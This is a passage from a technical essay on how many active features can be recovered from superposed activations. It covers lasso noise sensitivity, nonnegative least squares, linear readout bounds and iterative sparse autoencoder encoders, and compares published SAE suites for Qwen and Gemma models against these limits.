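Research on super-resolution studies the same problem. In microscopy, for example, researchers try to locate glowing molecules in an image blurred by the lens. Each possible position corresponds to a feature, the brightness there is the feature's nonnegative strength, and the lens transmits only low frequencies. *Sparse non-negative super-resolution* (2018) proves that for suitable kinds of blur, 2k + 1 samples uniquely determine k sources, however close together they are. *A mathematical theory of resolution limits for super-resolution of positive sources* (2022) restates an older result that the limit of (d − 1)/2 active features still holds if the noise is small enough.

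How small the noise must be depends on how the active features cluster. *Super-resolution of positive near-colliding point sources* (2022) shows that, for a cluster of k sources, even the best possible decoder has a worst-case error in the strengths proportional to the noise multiplied by the (2k − 1)th power of the super-resolution factor. This factor measures how much finer the spacing is than the detail the lens transmits, and for neighbouring features in our example it is proportional to N/d. The error therefore grows linearly with N/d for one active feature, as the cube for two and as the fifth power for three, as in the examples above. The exponent is the same for complex sources, so knowing that the strengths are positive doesn't remove the problem.

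Supports without clusters are much easier to recover. Morgenshtern and Candès (2015), in *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources*, prove that a linear program recovers positive sources stably, and that its accuracy depends on how many sources are close together. The program minimises the total absolute mismatch over nonnegative codes, with no sparsity penalty. *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources on an Arbitrarily Fine Grid* (2020) studies the same method with no limit on N and finds the problem particularly easy when the sources are separated by slightly more than one wavelength of the highest transmitted frequency.

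But random supports soon contain clusters as the number of active features grows. The natural distance for counting them is 1/d of the circle, which spans 16 neighbouring features in our example. With 64 active features chosen at random in about 4,096 dimensions, we should expect about one pair closer than this, and with 416, about 42 pairs. The noiseless limit of 2,047 active features is therefore a poor guide to what the arrangement can do with noisy activations.

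### Noise amplification with random directions

For random directions, the typical threshold for least-sum decoding survives noise, but the error grows without limit near it. Since x no longer equals Az exactly, the decoder can't insist on an exact match. The usual replacement minimises

½‖x − Az‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

over nonnegative codes, where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Statisticians call this method the nonnegative lasso.

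Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, calculated its worst-case error for signed codes with the best choice of λ. The calculation uses state evolution and works in the same way for nonnegative codes. Let the noise have variance σ² in each coordinate, and let e now be the average squared error per feature. Adding the noise to the interference variance of e/δ derived earlier gives

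v = σ² + e/δ.

Let M be the worst-case squared error from the earlier denoising problem, which has noise of variance 1. With noise of variance v, the error is Mv. Once the decoder has settled, e = M(σ² + e/δ), and solving for e gives

e = Mσ² / (1 − M/δ).

The total error energy in the code is Ne, and the total noise energy in the activation is dσ². Their ratio is

(M/δ) / (1 − M/δ).

The denominator reaches zero at the noiseless threshold, where M = δ. Each error creates interference that causes further errors, and at the threshold this feedback no longer dies out. Above the threshold, the worst-case error is unbounded, as *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (2010) also states.

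At δ = 1/16 and half the recovery threshold, a fraction 0.00635 of features is active. The best threshold in the denoising problem is t ≈ 1.87, which gives M ≈ 0.0369 and M/δ ≈ 0.59. The ratio is 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44. The next table gives the ratio at other points for 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Active features k | Share of the typical threshold | Error energy / noise energy |
|---|---|---|
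| 208 | 25% | 0.52 |
| 416 | 50% | 1.44 |
| 624 | 75% | 4.1 |
| 749 | 90% | 12 |

When the number of active features is a quarter of the threshold, the error in the code is smaller than the noise in the activation, because the penalty removes part of the noise. With 1,048,576 features and 209 active, which is half their lower threshold, the error is about 1.25 times the noise.

Donoho and colleagues tested the formula on signed codes with strengths chosen to be nearly the worst possible. With N = 4,000 and δ = ¼, the predicted ratio at half the threshold was 1.50 and the measured one was 1.48. At 95% of the threshold, they were 22.3 and 22.5. The agreement was poorer for δ = 0.1, where the predicted ratio at 95% of the threshold was 20.6 but the measured one was 12.6 with 1,500 features, 15.9 with 4,000 and 18.8 with 8,000. The formula describes very large problems, and when δ is small, the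 measured ratio can approach the prediction slowly as the number of features grows.

Other decoders may tolerate noise at higher ρ. In one example from *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), the lasso needs about 3.3 times as many dimensions as an ideal decoder to keep the noise sensitivity finite.

### Finding the active features despite noise

The decoder can report the wrong features even when its total error is small. With 416 active features and t = 1.87, about 3% of the inactive features exceed the threshold by chance, so the decoder reports about 2,000 inactive features as active, most with small strengths.

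A higher cut-off removes these but also removes weak features that are present. Before thresholding, the decoder's value for each feature is its true strength plus an error with standard deviation of at most √v, which is 1.56σ here. With a cut-off of 5√v, we should expect about 0.02 false detections among all the inactive features. A feature of strength 9√v, or about 14σ, has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of falling below that cut-off. We assume here that the errors remain normally distributed far into the tails.

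To get a limit on k, suppose all active features have strength 1 and require 9√v to be at most 1. Without noise, the typical limit for 65,536 features is 832. If the noise energy is 1% of the activation's energy, the limit falls to about 680, and at 10% it falls to about 280. Allowing a different number of mistakes would change these figures somewhat. If the strengths vary, the weakest feature we need to find sets the limit.

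Rounding to bfloat16 barely affects the limit for random directions, because the rounding error has only about 0.0002% of the activation's energy. But it was enough to confuse codes with three active features in the cyclic arrangement.

### When nonnegativity can replace the sparsity penalty

The lasso's penalty prevents the decoder from using many features to reproduce the noise. For some dictionaries, the sign constraint alone can prevent this. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) studies nonnegative least squares, which minimises the reconstruction error with no penalty.

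Slawski and Hein's condition is a stronger version of the half-space condition. With every direction scaled to length 1, each unit vector h has a smallest inner product with the directions, and τ₀ is the largest value of this minimum over all h. The half-space condition requires τ₀ to be positive, while theirs requires it to stay above a fixed positive constant as the dictionary grows.

The inner product of h with Az is at least τ₀ times the sum of the strengths. It is also at most ‖Az‖, because h has length 1. Hence

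sum of strengths ≤ ‖Az‖/τ₀.

Every active feature pushes the activation further along h, so large strengths would make the fit worse. If strengths could also be negative, huge ones could cancel in the activation. Slawski and Hein show that when the data are pure noise, the squared error behaves like an ordinary squared error plus a penalty proportional to the square of the total strength.

We can also calculate how much noise the decoder can fit. Suppose no feature is active, so x = w, and let ẑ be the code the decoder returns. The remaining error w − Aẑ must be perpendicular to Aẑ, since otherwise rescaling the code would improve the fit. Therefore ‖Aẑ‖² equals the inner product of w with Aẑ. If m is the largest inner product of w with any feature direction, this is at most m times the sum of the strengths, and so at most m‖Aẑ‖/τ₀. Dividing by ‖Aẑ‖ gives

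‖Aẑ‖ ≤ m/τ₀.

For normal noise and 65,536 features, m is usually below 4.7σ. The noise vector in 4,096 dimensions is about 64σ long. With τ₀ = ½, the decoder can reproduce at most 9.4σ of it, or about 2% of the noise energy.

For the dictionary of random directions with a row of ones, τ₀ is about 1/64. The bound is then about 300σ, which is larger than the norm of the noise vector, so it gives no useful guarantee. The slight tilt that makes sparse codes unique without noise is therefore too small for this argument to work with noise.

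If features are active, the main theorem also requires a condition related to the lower restricted isometry condition, for vectors concentrated on k entries. The squared error in the code is then at most of order kσ² ln N, the same order as for the lasso. A decoder given the support in advance would reduce this error only by a factor of about ln N. Random dictionaries with nonnegative entries satisfy both conditions if d is at least a constant times k ln N. But the theorem's constants are far too large to give a usable limit on k. Even with τ₀² = ¾, the bound is at least 20,000 times kσ² ln N.

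Identifying the support depends on a version of τ₀ specific to that support. This margin measures how far the inactive directions lie to one side of a hyperplane that contains all the active ones, so it quantifies the earlier test for whether a code is the only nonnegative solution. The active features must be stronger when the margin is smaller. If every pair of directions has the same positive cosine, the squared margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

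In one set of experiments, Slawski and Hein drew the dictionary's entries uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives an average cosine of about ¾ between directions. The table shows the largest error in any feature's strength, averaged over 100 runs, for 5,000 features in 500 dimensions. Active features had strengths between 1.1 and 2.2.

| Active features k | Nonnegative least squares | Nonnegative lasso |
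|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 125 | 1.91 | 2.17 |

When both methods used a cut-off to remove small strengths, nonnegative least squares also found the correct support more often than the lasso, especially when features were weak or many were active. Without a cut-off, the lasso never found the correct support in these experiments. However, this kind of dictionary suits the sign constraint particularly well.

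The paper also identifies dictionaries for which the constraint does not help:

- **Perpendicular directions.** These satisfy the half-space condition, but τ₀² is only 1/N. If the data are pure noise and N = d, about half the features become active and the decoder reproduces about half the noise energy.
- **Directions that resemble only their neighbours.** If the cosine between two directions falls off exponentially with their distance in a list, τ₀² again shrinks in proportion to 1/N.
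- **Gaussian random directions with N well above 2d.** The half-space condition almost certainly fails, and the decoder can fit any activation perfectly, including pure noise.

These examples fail for the same reason. Slawski and Hein show that τ₀² can't exceed the average inner product over all pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself. τ₀ can be large only if this average is well above zero, so near-perpendicular directions, which help keep γ large, rule out a large τ₀.

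A large τ₀ also doesn't guarantee that the decoder finds the right features. In another experiment, the dictionary contained 200 overlapping bell curves, each sampled at 100 points, and five of them were active. This dictionary had τ₀² = 0.29, and nonnegative least squares reconstructed the signal almost as accurately as the nonnegative lasso. The estimated strengths were concentrated near the five true positions, but the decoder could not identify exactly which curves were active because neighbouring curves were too similar.

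## How many active features can be read in one step?

Least-sum decoding solves an optimisation problem for every activation, but a neuron in the next layer of a transformer can't do that. It takes one inner product with the residual stream, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. An ordinary SAE's encoder does the same for each feature.

Write bᵢ for the probe, the vector used to read feature i. Since x is a sum of feature directions, the inner product is

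bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. This sum is the interference. If every direction has length 1 and serves as its own probe, the reading equals the true strength plus the interference.

For random directions, each overlap aᵢ·aⱼ has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so k features active at strength 1 produce interference with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 features, 100 are active, and the readout reports every feature whose reading exceeds 0.5. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.156, and the readout usually finds all 100 but also reports about 45 absent features. With 400 active, it misses about 22 and reports about 3,600 absent ones. Least-sum decoding typically recovers both codes exactly.

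### Exact readouts fail with two active features

In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, a one-step readout with a ReLU is exact when one feature is active. When two are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by ½, so both read as ½.

No choice of probes avoids such errors. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that if N is larger than d, a single linear map followed by a ReLU can't exactly recover every code with up to two active features. Before the ReLU, each reading is the sum of the active features' contributions. For feature 1's reading to be correct whether or not feature 2 is also active, feature 2 must contribute zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so each probe must be perpendicular to every direction except its own. The N directions would then be linearly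 independent, which is impossible in fewer than N dimensions. A bias doesn't help, because it adds the same amount in both cases.

The theorem is about recovering every code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that ReLU encoders recover most codes drawn from a suitable distribution.

### The quadratic cost of covering every support

Garg and colleagues allow some error. They ask how many dimensions d linear readouts need to estimate every feature's strength to within ε, whenever at most k features are active and all strengths are between −1 and 1. They prove that d of order k² log N is enough, and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(N/k).

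The upper bound uses random directions as their own probes. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then k active features produce interference of at most kμ, so it is enough to have μ = ε/k. For directions with random entries of ±1/√d, all overlaps stay below μ with probability at least 1 − p if

d = (2/μ²)[2 ln N + ln(1/p)].

Substituting ε/k for μ makes d proportional to k². Doubling the number of active features halves the overlap we can allow, and halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions.

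The lower bound has to hold for every choice of directions and probes. The inner products between probes and directions form an N by N matrix of rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, since each feature has to be read correctly when it is active alone. A theorem of Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/k in absolute value.

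One such entry isn't enough to cause an error of ε, so the proof shows that some row contains many. By Alon's theorem, every group of N/(4k + 1) features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those k features at strength 1 produces an error of more than ε.

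The code that causes this failure has only positive strengths, so the lower bound applies to nonnegative codes too.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't remove the quadratic lower bound either. If a probe with a bias and a ReLU can separate active from inactive features, then some cut-off on the plain inner product can too, because both operations are monotone and never reverse the order of two readings. Garg and colleagues therefore study cut-offs directly, for features that are off or on at strength 1, and obtain the same bound.

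Suppose we scale a probe so that its own feature reads as 1, and k other features each add more than 1/k to the reading. Activating only those k features gives a reading above 1, so any cut-off low enough to detect the probe's feature alone gives a false positive. If the k features instead each subtract more than 1/(k − 1), which is slightly larger than 1/k, activating the probe's feature with k − 1 of them gives a reading below zero, which is lower than when nothing is active. Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case, but covering the negative case changes only the constant.

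To illustrate the gap, Barin-Pacela and colleagues set the unspecified constant in the lower bound to one and estimate that linear readouts need about 20,000 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. The upper bound has explicit constants, but with ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01 it gives about 2.6 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give every feature its own axis. Neither bound is a reliable estimate at this size. The useful result is that the number of dimensions needed grows almost as k².

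### Typical supports cost much less

The worst case requires all k overlaps to shift the same reading in the same direction. If the active features are chosen without regard to the dictionary, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the interference grows as √k instead of k. To keep √(k/d) small, d only needs to grow in proportion to k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a bound for any fixed support. For random directions and strengths of at most 1, the interference on one feature reaches ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all N features shows that every reading is within ε, with probability at least 1 − p, if

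d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/p).

So d of order k log N suffices. For a million features with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, about 15,300 dimensions are enough. The typical threshold for least-sum decoding is about 1,200.

The bounds of Vompa and of Garg and colleagues are consistent because they apply to different requirements. Vompa fixes the support before drawing the dictionary, so each support has a small chance of failing. Most dictionaries therefore work for nearly all supports, which corresponds to the typical sense of recovery used earlier. Garg and colleagues require one dictionary to work for all supports.

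We can get from one to the other by making p smaller than 1 divided by the number of supports. There are about (eN/k)^k supports, so the logarithm in Vompa's bound grows by about k ln(eN/k), and the required d is again of order k² log(N/k).

Vompa tested the predicted failure rates on random dictionaries with 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions. Each trial had 2 to 24 features active at strength 1, no noise, and a tolerance between 0.1 and 0.9. Each combination of settings had 40,000 trials. To limit sampling error, the comparison included only combinations with at least 100 failures, so it covered failure rates down to 0.25%. As failures became rarer, the measured rates converged on a prediction that treats the interference as normally distributed.

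### Limits for 65,536 features

Suppose d = 4,096, N = 65,536 and the tolerance is 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one.

The largest overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.10, and the formula of Garg and colleagues guarantees with 99% probability that it is below 0.114. If so, four active features produce interference of at most 0.46, while five could exceed 0.5. The argument therefore guarantees that four active features can be read in one step, whichever four they are.

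This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that all the overlaps could be as large as the largest one. Summing Vompa's tail bound over all supports of six features gives a total failure probability of roughly one in a million, so six are also safe. Nine are too many, because the nine largest positive overlaps for an average feature add up to about 0.54.

For a fixed support and a failure probability of 0.01, Vompa's bound gives

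k ≤ 4,096 × 0.25 / (2 × 16.39) ≈ 31.

This is again only a sufficient condition. The normal approximation allows about 37 active features. False reports are the greater risk because absent features far outnumber active ones, so we can also move the cut-off to about 0.58, which raises the limit to about 50.

| Decoder | Supports covered | Active features k | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, largest overlap | every | 4 | sufficient |
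| One-step, sum over supports | every | 6 | sufficient |
| One-step, Vompa's bound | a fixed one, with 99% probability | 31 | sufficient |
| One-step, best cut-off | a fixed one, with 99% probability | about 50 | estimate |
| Least-sum | every | 213 | threshold |
| Least-sum | almost every | 832 | threshold |

The comparison makes the one-step readout look better than it is, because least-sum decoding also recovers the exact strengths, whatever they are. If the weakest active feature has strength 0.2 while others have strength 1, the tolerance has to be about 0.1, and Vompa's bound falls from 31 active features to one. That bound assumes the worst case, in which nearly all the other features are at full strength. The variance of the interference is the sum of their squared strengths divided by d, so many weak features interfere less than a few strong ones. Independent noise adds to this variance.

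### What nonnegative strengths change

If strengths can't be negative, negative readings can be ignored, so a ReLU can remove negative interference on absent features with no downside. For random directions this helps only a little, because it halves the number of possible false reports and the limit depends only logarithmically on that number. With the normal approximation and a cut-off of 0.5, the limit rises from about 37 active features to about 39.

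At most d + 1 directions in d dimensions can have pairwise negative inner products, so a larger dictionary can't have only negative overlaps. The triangle in the plane reaches this limit for d = 2. Negative interference also lowers the readings of active features, and a ReLU can't reverse this.

Positive overlaps cause a different problem. Signed strengths would partly cancel, but positive strengths only add up. If every pair of directions has the same cosine c, the reading of feature i is

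(1 − c)zᵢ + c × (sum of all strengths).

With c = 0.02 and 31 features active at strength 1, the second term is 0.62, so every absent feature passes a cut-off of 0.5. A TopK encoder avoids this error because the second term is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A fixed bias works only if the total strength hardly varies. The tilt of the dictionary with a row of ones is too small to cause much error here.

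Better probes can also remove the shared component. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose we add the same unit vector h to a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, with h nearly perpendicular to them all. The resulting directions have cosines of about ½ and satisfy the half-space condition by a wide margin. The original vectors cᵢ still work as probes because they are nearly perpendicular to h. A dictionary can therefore have both a large shared component and accurate one-step readouts. However, if we scale the directions to length 1, the probes need length √2, which doubles the noise variance in each reading.

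Garg and colleagues also add a second common vector to the probes. In their construction, all the directions nearly coincide, all the probes nearly coincide, and each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own direction, yet the readouts remain accurate. In SAEs, the encoder weights act as probes and the decoder weights as directions, so the differences often found between them don't show that either is wrong.

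### Removing interference in several steps

The message-passing decoder improves on its first one-step readout by repeating the readout on what remains of the activation. In the example with 100 active features, the state-evolution formula predicts that the variance of the interference falls by at least 81% per round. The first round therefore reduces its standard deviation from 0.156 to at most 0.068. A cut-off of 0.5 is then more than seven standard deviations away, so the 45 false reports disappear. With 400 active features, it takes about five rounds to bring the expected number of false reports below 0.01.

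Matching pursuit is a simpler iterative method. It selects the feature with the largest inner product, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activation and repeats the process on the remainder. With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), activating feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 2 gives the activation (2.2, 1.6). The readings are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, although feature 2 is absent. Matching pursuit selects feature 3 and subtracts 2.6 times its direction, leaving (0.64, −0.48). The new readings are 0.64, −0.48 and 0, so it selects feature 1 next. Two steps find the correct support, but the estimated strengths are 0.64 and 2.6 instead of 1 and 2. The method can also select an absent feature first, as it does with feature 3 when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1.

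*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds this procedure into an SAE called MP-SAE. Each step is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on the features already selected, so the whole encoder can find features that a single linear readout misses. On activations from four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than one-step SAEs with the same number of active features. The features in its dictionaries overlapped more overall, but those it selected together overlapped less. Costa and colleagues caution that the method is greedy and may be brittle under extreme noise.

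Vompa's alternative, IHT-SAE, starts from the output of a TopK encoder. In each round it computes the part of the activation not yet explained and takes the inner products of that part with the feature directions. It uses these to correct all the strengths together, then keeps the k largest. Vompa compared the encoders on the vision model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with up to 32 active features. The loss columns show how much the model's downstream loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

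| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four rounds of IHT-SAE cut the added loss roughly in half. On Qwen3-4B, extra rounds increased the added loss, while MP-SAE reduced it by more than half. Vompa attributes the difference to the distribution of feature strengths. In the language model, a few features are far stronger than the rest, and matching pursuit can subtract these first.

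### Does a better encoder find the right features?

O'Neill and colleagues study the amortisation gap, the difference between a trained encoder's code for an activation and the best sparse code for it. An encoder amortises the work of finding codes by learning one fixed map during training instead of solving a new problem for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

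In synthetic tests with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues gave several encoders the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder on the correlation between true and estimated strengths. Optimising the strengths separately for each activation, starting from the SAE's output, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each activation's strengths iteratively, beat the other encoders by more than 10%.

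These tests were hard for any method, because three active features is almost exactly the least-sum limit for signed codes of this size. The strengths came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, which puts any encoder that ends in a ReLU at a disadvantage. A larger test used 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 features active, well below the limit of about 49. The one-step encoder trailed the encoder with a hidden layer by slightly more in this test than in the smaller ones.

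On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the encoder with a hidden layer had a normalised error of 0.055 with 31 active features on average, compared with 0.061 and 36 for the ordinary SAE. Its features were also easier to interpret. Given descriptions of the features, a language model predicted where they would be active with a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. An iterative encoder, which O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised for this scale, had a higher error of 0.070 but used only about 19 active features.

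However, lower reconstruction error does not always mean that an SAE has learned the true features better. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features were active at a time, with nonnegative strengths, and the features were correlated and partly arranged in hierarchies. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction.

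For independent random directions and supports, the typical least-sum limit at this size would be about 140 active features, while Vompa's bound guarantees one-step readout for only six. The benchmark therefore lies in the range where an iterative decoder with the true dictionary should have a large advantage. But the SAEs had to learn their dictionaries, which had only 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number. A more flexible encoder can use a wrong dictionary to fit the activation more closely. The synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues had the same problem.

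Their results on real models are more favourable to iteration when the dictionary is learned with it. For Gemma-2-2B, simple classifiers detected concepts better from iterative codes than from TopK SAE codes on all eight datasets. On Pythia-70M, iterative coding was the only unsupervised method to do better than classifiers trained on the raw activations.

### Could a transformer decode iteratively?

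A model's own layers may be able to decode features in more than one step. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, later layers could in principle subtract interference that earlier ones had identified. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can implement learned iterative decoders, and infers that language models could store features too densely for an ordinary SAE to read. The proof concerns sparse recovery problems given to the model in its context, not the decoding of its own residual stream. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

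The number of neurons is one limit on how many features a layer can read in one step, because each round of the decoders above computes and thresholds a separate reading for every feature. A layer with a hidden width four times that of the stream has 16,384 neurons, enough for a quarter of 65,536 features. Garg and colleagues also note that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons. But a model may not need to decode every feature at every layer, and a neuron that depends on only a few features can tolerate interference among the rest.

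A model could also reduce interference when it writes the features. Vompa tested this by adjusting the strengths of the active features so that their one-step readings stood out from those of the absent ones. If interference would lower a feature's reading from 1 to 0, for example, writing it at strength 2 restores the reading to 1. Changing one feature's strength also changes the other readings, so the method optimises all the strengths together. In synthetic tests, one-step readouts then outperformed the ordinary linear decoder. Vompa computed the adjustment separately for each code with 200 optimisation steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer layer could learn to make it.

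## Where do real residual streams lie relative to these limits?

Placing a model on the (δ, ρ) diagram requires its width d, the dictionary size N and the number k of features active per token, all of which come with published SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with TopK SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), which uses SAEs from both suites, gives the width of Gemma 3 4B as 2,560. The Pythia-160M row in the table comes from the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues.

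For each dictionary, the table shows the largest k on offer. The threshold is the typical one for nonnegative codes and random directions.

| Model and width d | N | δ | k | ρ | Typical threshold | k as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 768 | 4,096 | 0.188 | 40 | 0.052 | 0.316 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2,048 | 32,768 | 0.063 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.203 | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.063 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.203 | 12% |
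| Qwen3.5-27B, 5,120 | 81,920 | 0.063 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.203 | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.016 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.137 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2,560 | 16,384 | 0.156 | 150 | 0.059 | 0.290 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2,560 | 65,536 | 0.039 | 150 | 0.059 | 0.175 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2,560 | 262,144 | 0.0098 | 150 | 0.059 | 0.123 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2,560 | 1,048,576 | 0.0024 | 150 | 0.059 | 0.094 | 63% |

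Every row lies below the typical threshold. If we interpolate between the uniform thresholds found earlier, five of the nine rows lie below those too. The exceptions are Qwen3-30B-A3B and the three larger Gemma dictionaries. One-step readouts have a much lower limit. We estimated it earlier at about 50 active features of equal strength for Qwen3-8B's dimensions, and that model's SAEs use 50 or 100.

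If the table's values for k, N and the threshold are right, least-sum decoding could recover these codes with capacity to spare, but all three are less certain than they appear in the table.

### Training sets the number of active features

The value of k in a TopK SAE is a setting that the researchers choose. JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed k, but McDougall and colleagues steer the average towards a target k* by adding the penalty

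λ(2/k*)(k − k*)²

to the reconstruction error, where λ sets its weight. For the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150. With 65,536 features, these correspond to 2%, 11% and 33% of the limit. The targets are also only nominal averages. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, gives the largest class a range of 60 to 150, and individual tokens can lie well above or below the average.

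Feature quality does not determine a value of k either. For Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher k improved reconstruction but had little effect on how well a language model could interpret the features.

An extreme example is *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, one person's unreviewed release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its entry for layer 8 reports an average of 1,151 active features and appears to list 1,536 dimensions and 49,152 features in total. If those sizes are right, ρ is 0.75, above the typical threshold of 0.164, which corresponds to 252 active features. The average of 1,151 also exceeds 767, the largest k for which any arrangement of features in 1,536 dimensions can make every nonnegative code unique.

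This SAE explains 97% of the variance, but that is weak evidence that the model has 1,151 features active at once. If a dictionary's directions surround the origin, every vector, even pure noise, has an exact nonnegative code with at most d active features. Low error therefore becomes weaker evidence as the number of active features, k, approaches d.

Setting k too low causes a different problem, which Peng and colleagues illustrate with a general feature for pets and specific features for dogs and cats. A text about dogs should activate both "pet" and "dog", but an SAE allowed too few active features can learn the sum of the two directions as a single feature, and likewise for cats. The SAE then has fewer active features than the model, and its two learned directions overlap because both contain the pet direction.

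Peng and colleagues found this pattern in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. They looked for a feature that detects the prefix "a". In an SAE with 512 features, the best candidate detected 88% to 100% of the examples in each of four subgroups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048 features, the best candidate detected every "ah" example but only 24% to 39% of the examples in the other subgroups, which had their own features. With 131,072 features, there was again a general "a" feature, which detected at least 93% of each subgroup.

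The two smaller SAEs had k = 32 and the largest had k = 128. The temporary loss of the general feature disappeared when the smaller SAEs also used k = 128, which suggests that the low k caused it.

Among the features that best detected the various "a" prefixes, the median cosine between directions also fell, from 0.144 with 32,768 features and k = 64 to 0.008 with 131,072 features and k = 128. Because N and k both increased, we cannot separate their effects. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Chanin and colleagues, who showed that a wrongly chosen k makes learned directions correlated and suggested tuning k by how close to perpendicular the directions are.

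### What the reconstruction error can hide

If an SAE reproduced every activation exactly, its maximum number of active features would be an upper limit on the model's k. Peng and colleagues prove that no exact dictionary can have a smaller maximum than the true dictionary. The proof assumes that both dictionaries satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition and that the model uses its features in sufficiently varied combinations.

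Real SAEs reconstruct activations with substantial error. Nelson and colleagues scale every input to length 1, so the squared error of 0.166 for their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M means that about 17% of the activation's squared length is missing. If this error consists of features that the SAE left out, and their directions are nearly perpendicular, eight features as strong as the 40 active ones would account for it. At half the strength it would take 32, and at one fifth it would take about 199. In the last case the model would have 239 active features, just under the typical limit of 243 for this dictionary. Including the omitted features would also increase N, which lowers the limit.

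So a model could be at 100% of the limit while its SAE is at 16%, if the model uses many weak features. The SAE's error could also come from curved structure, poor encoding or slightly wrong directions, and we can't identify the cause from the error alone.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* reports errors of about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features and about 34% for Qwen-Scope at layer 31 of Qwen3-8B, with k = 100. Part of the larger error may come from a data mismatch, because the Qwen team trained its SAEs on pretraining text and the triage study used clinical questions.

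Even an error of 34% implies some sparse structure. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 best-aligned of 65,536 random directions explain only about 21% of the squared length, leaving an error of 79%.

Treating the SAE's error as random noise, however, lowers the limit for Qwen3-8B from 832 to about 82 if the 34% refers to squared length, or to about 240 if it refers to length. Both values use the earlier cut-off for noisy activations and features of equal strength. The SAE's k of 100 lies between them.

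### Features missing from the dictionary

McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and describe measuring how much SAEs miss as an open problem. The N in the table is the size of a trained dictionary, so the model's own dictionary may be much larger.

An error in N matters less for the threshold than an error in k. Even if a stream with 4,096 dimensions stored a billion features in random directions, the typical limit would still be about 180 active features, above the 100 that are active in the Qwen3-8B SAE. But if the SAE also misses many active features at each token, the true k is higher than 100 by the number it misses.

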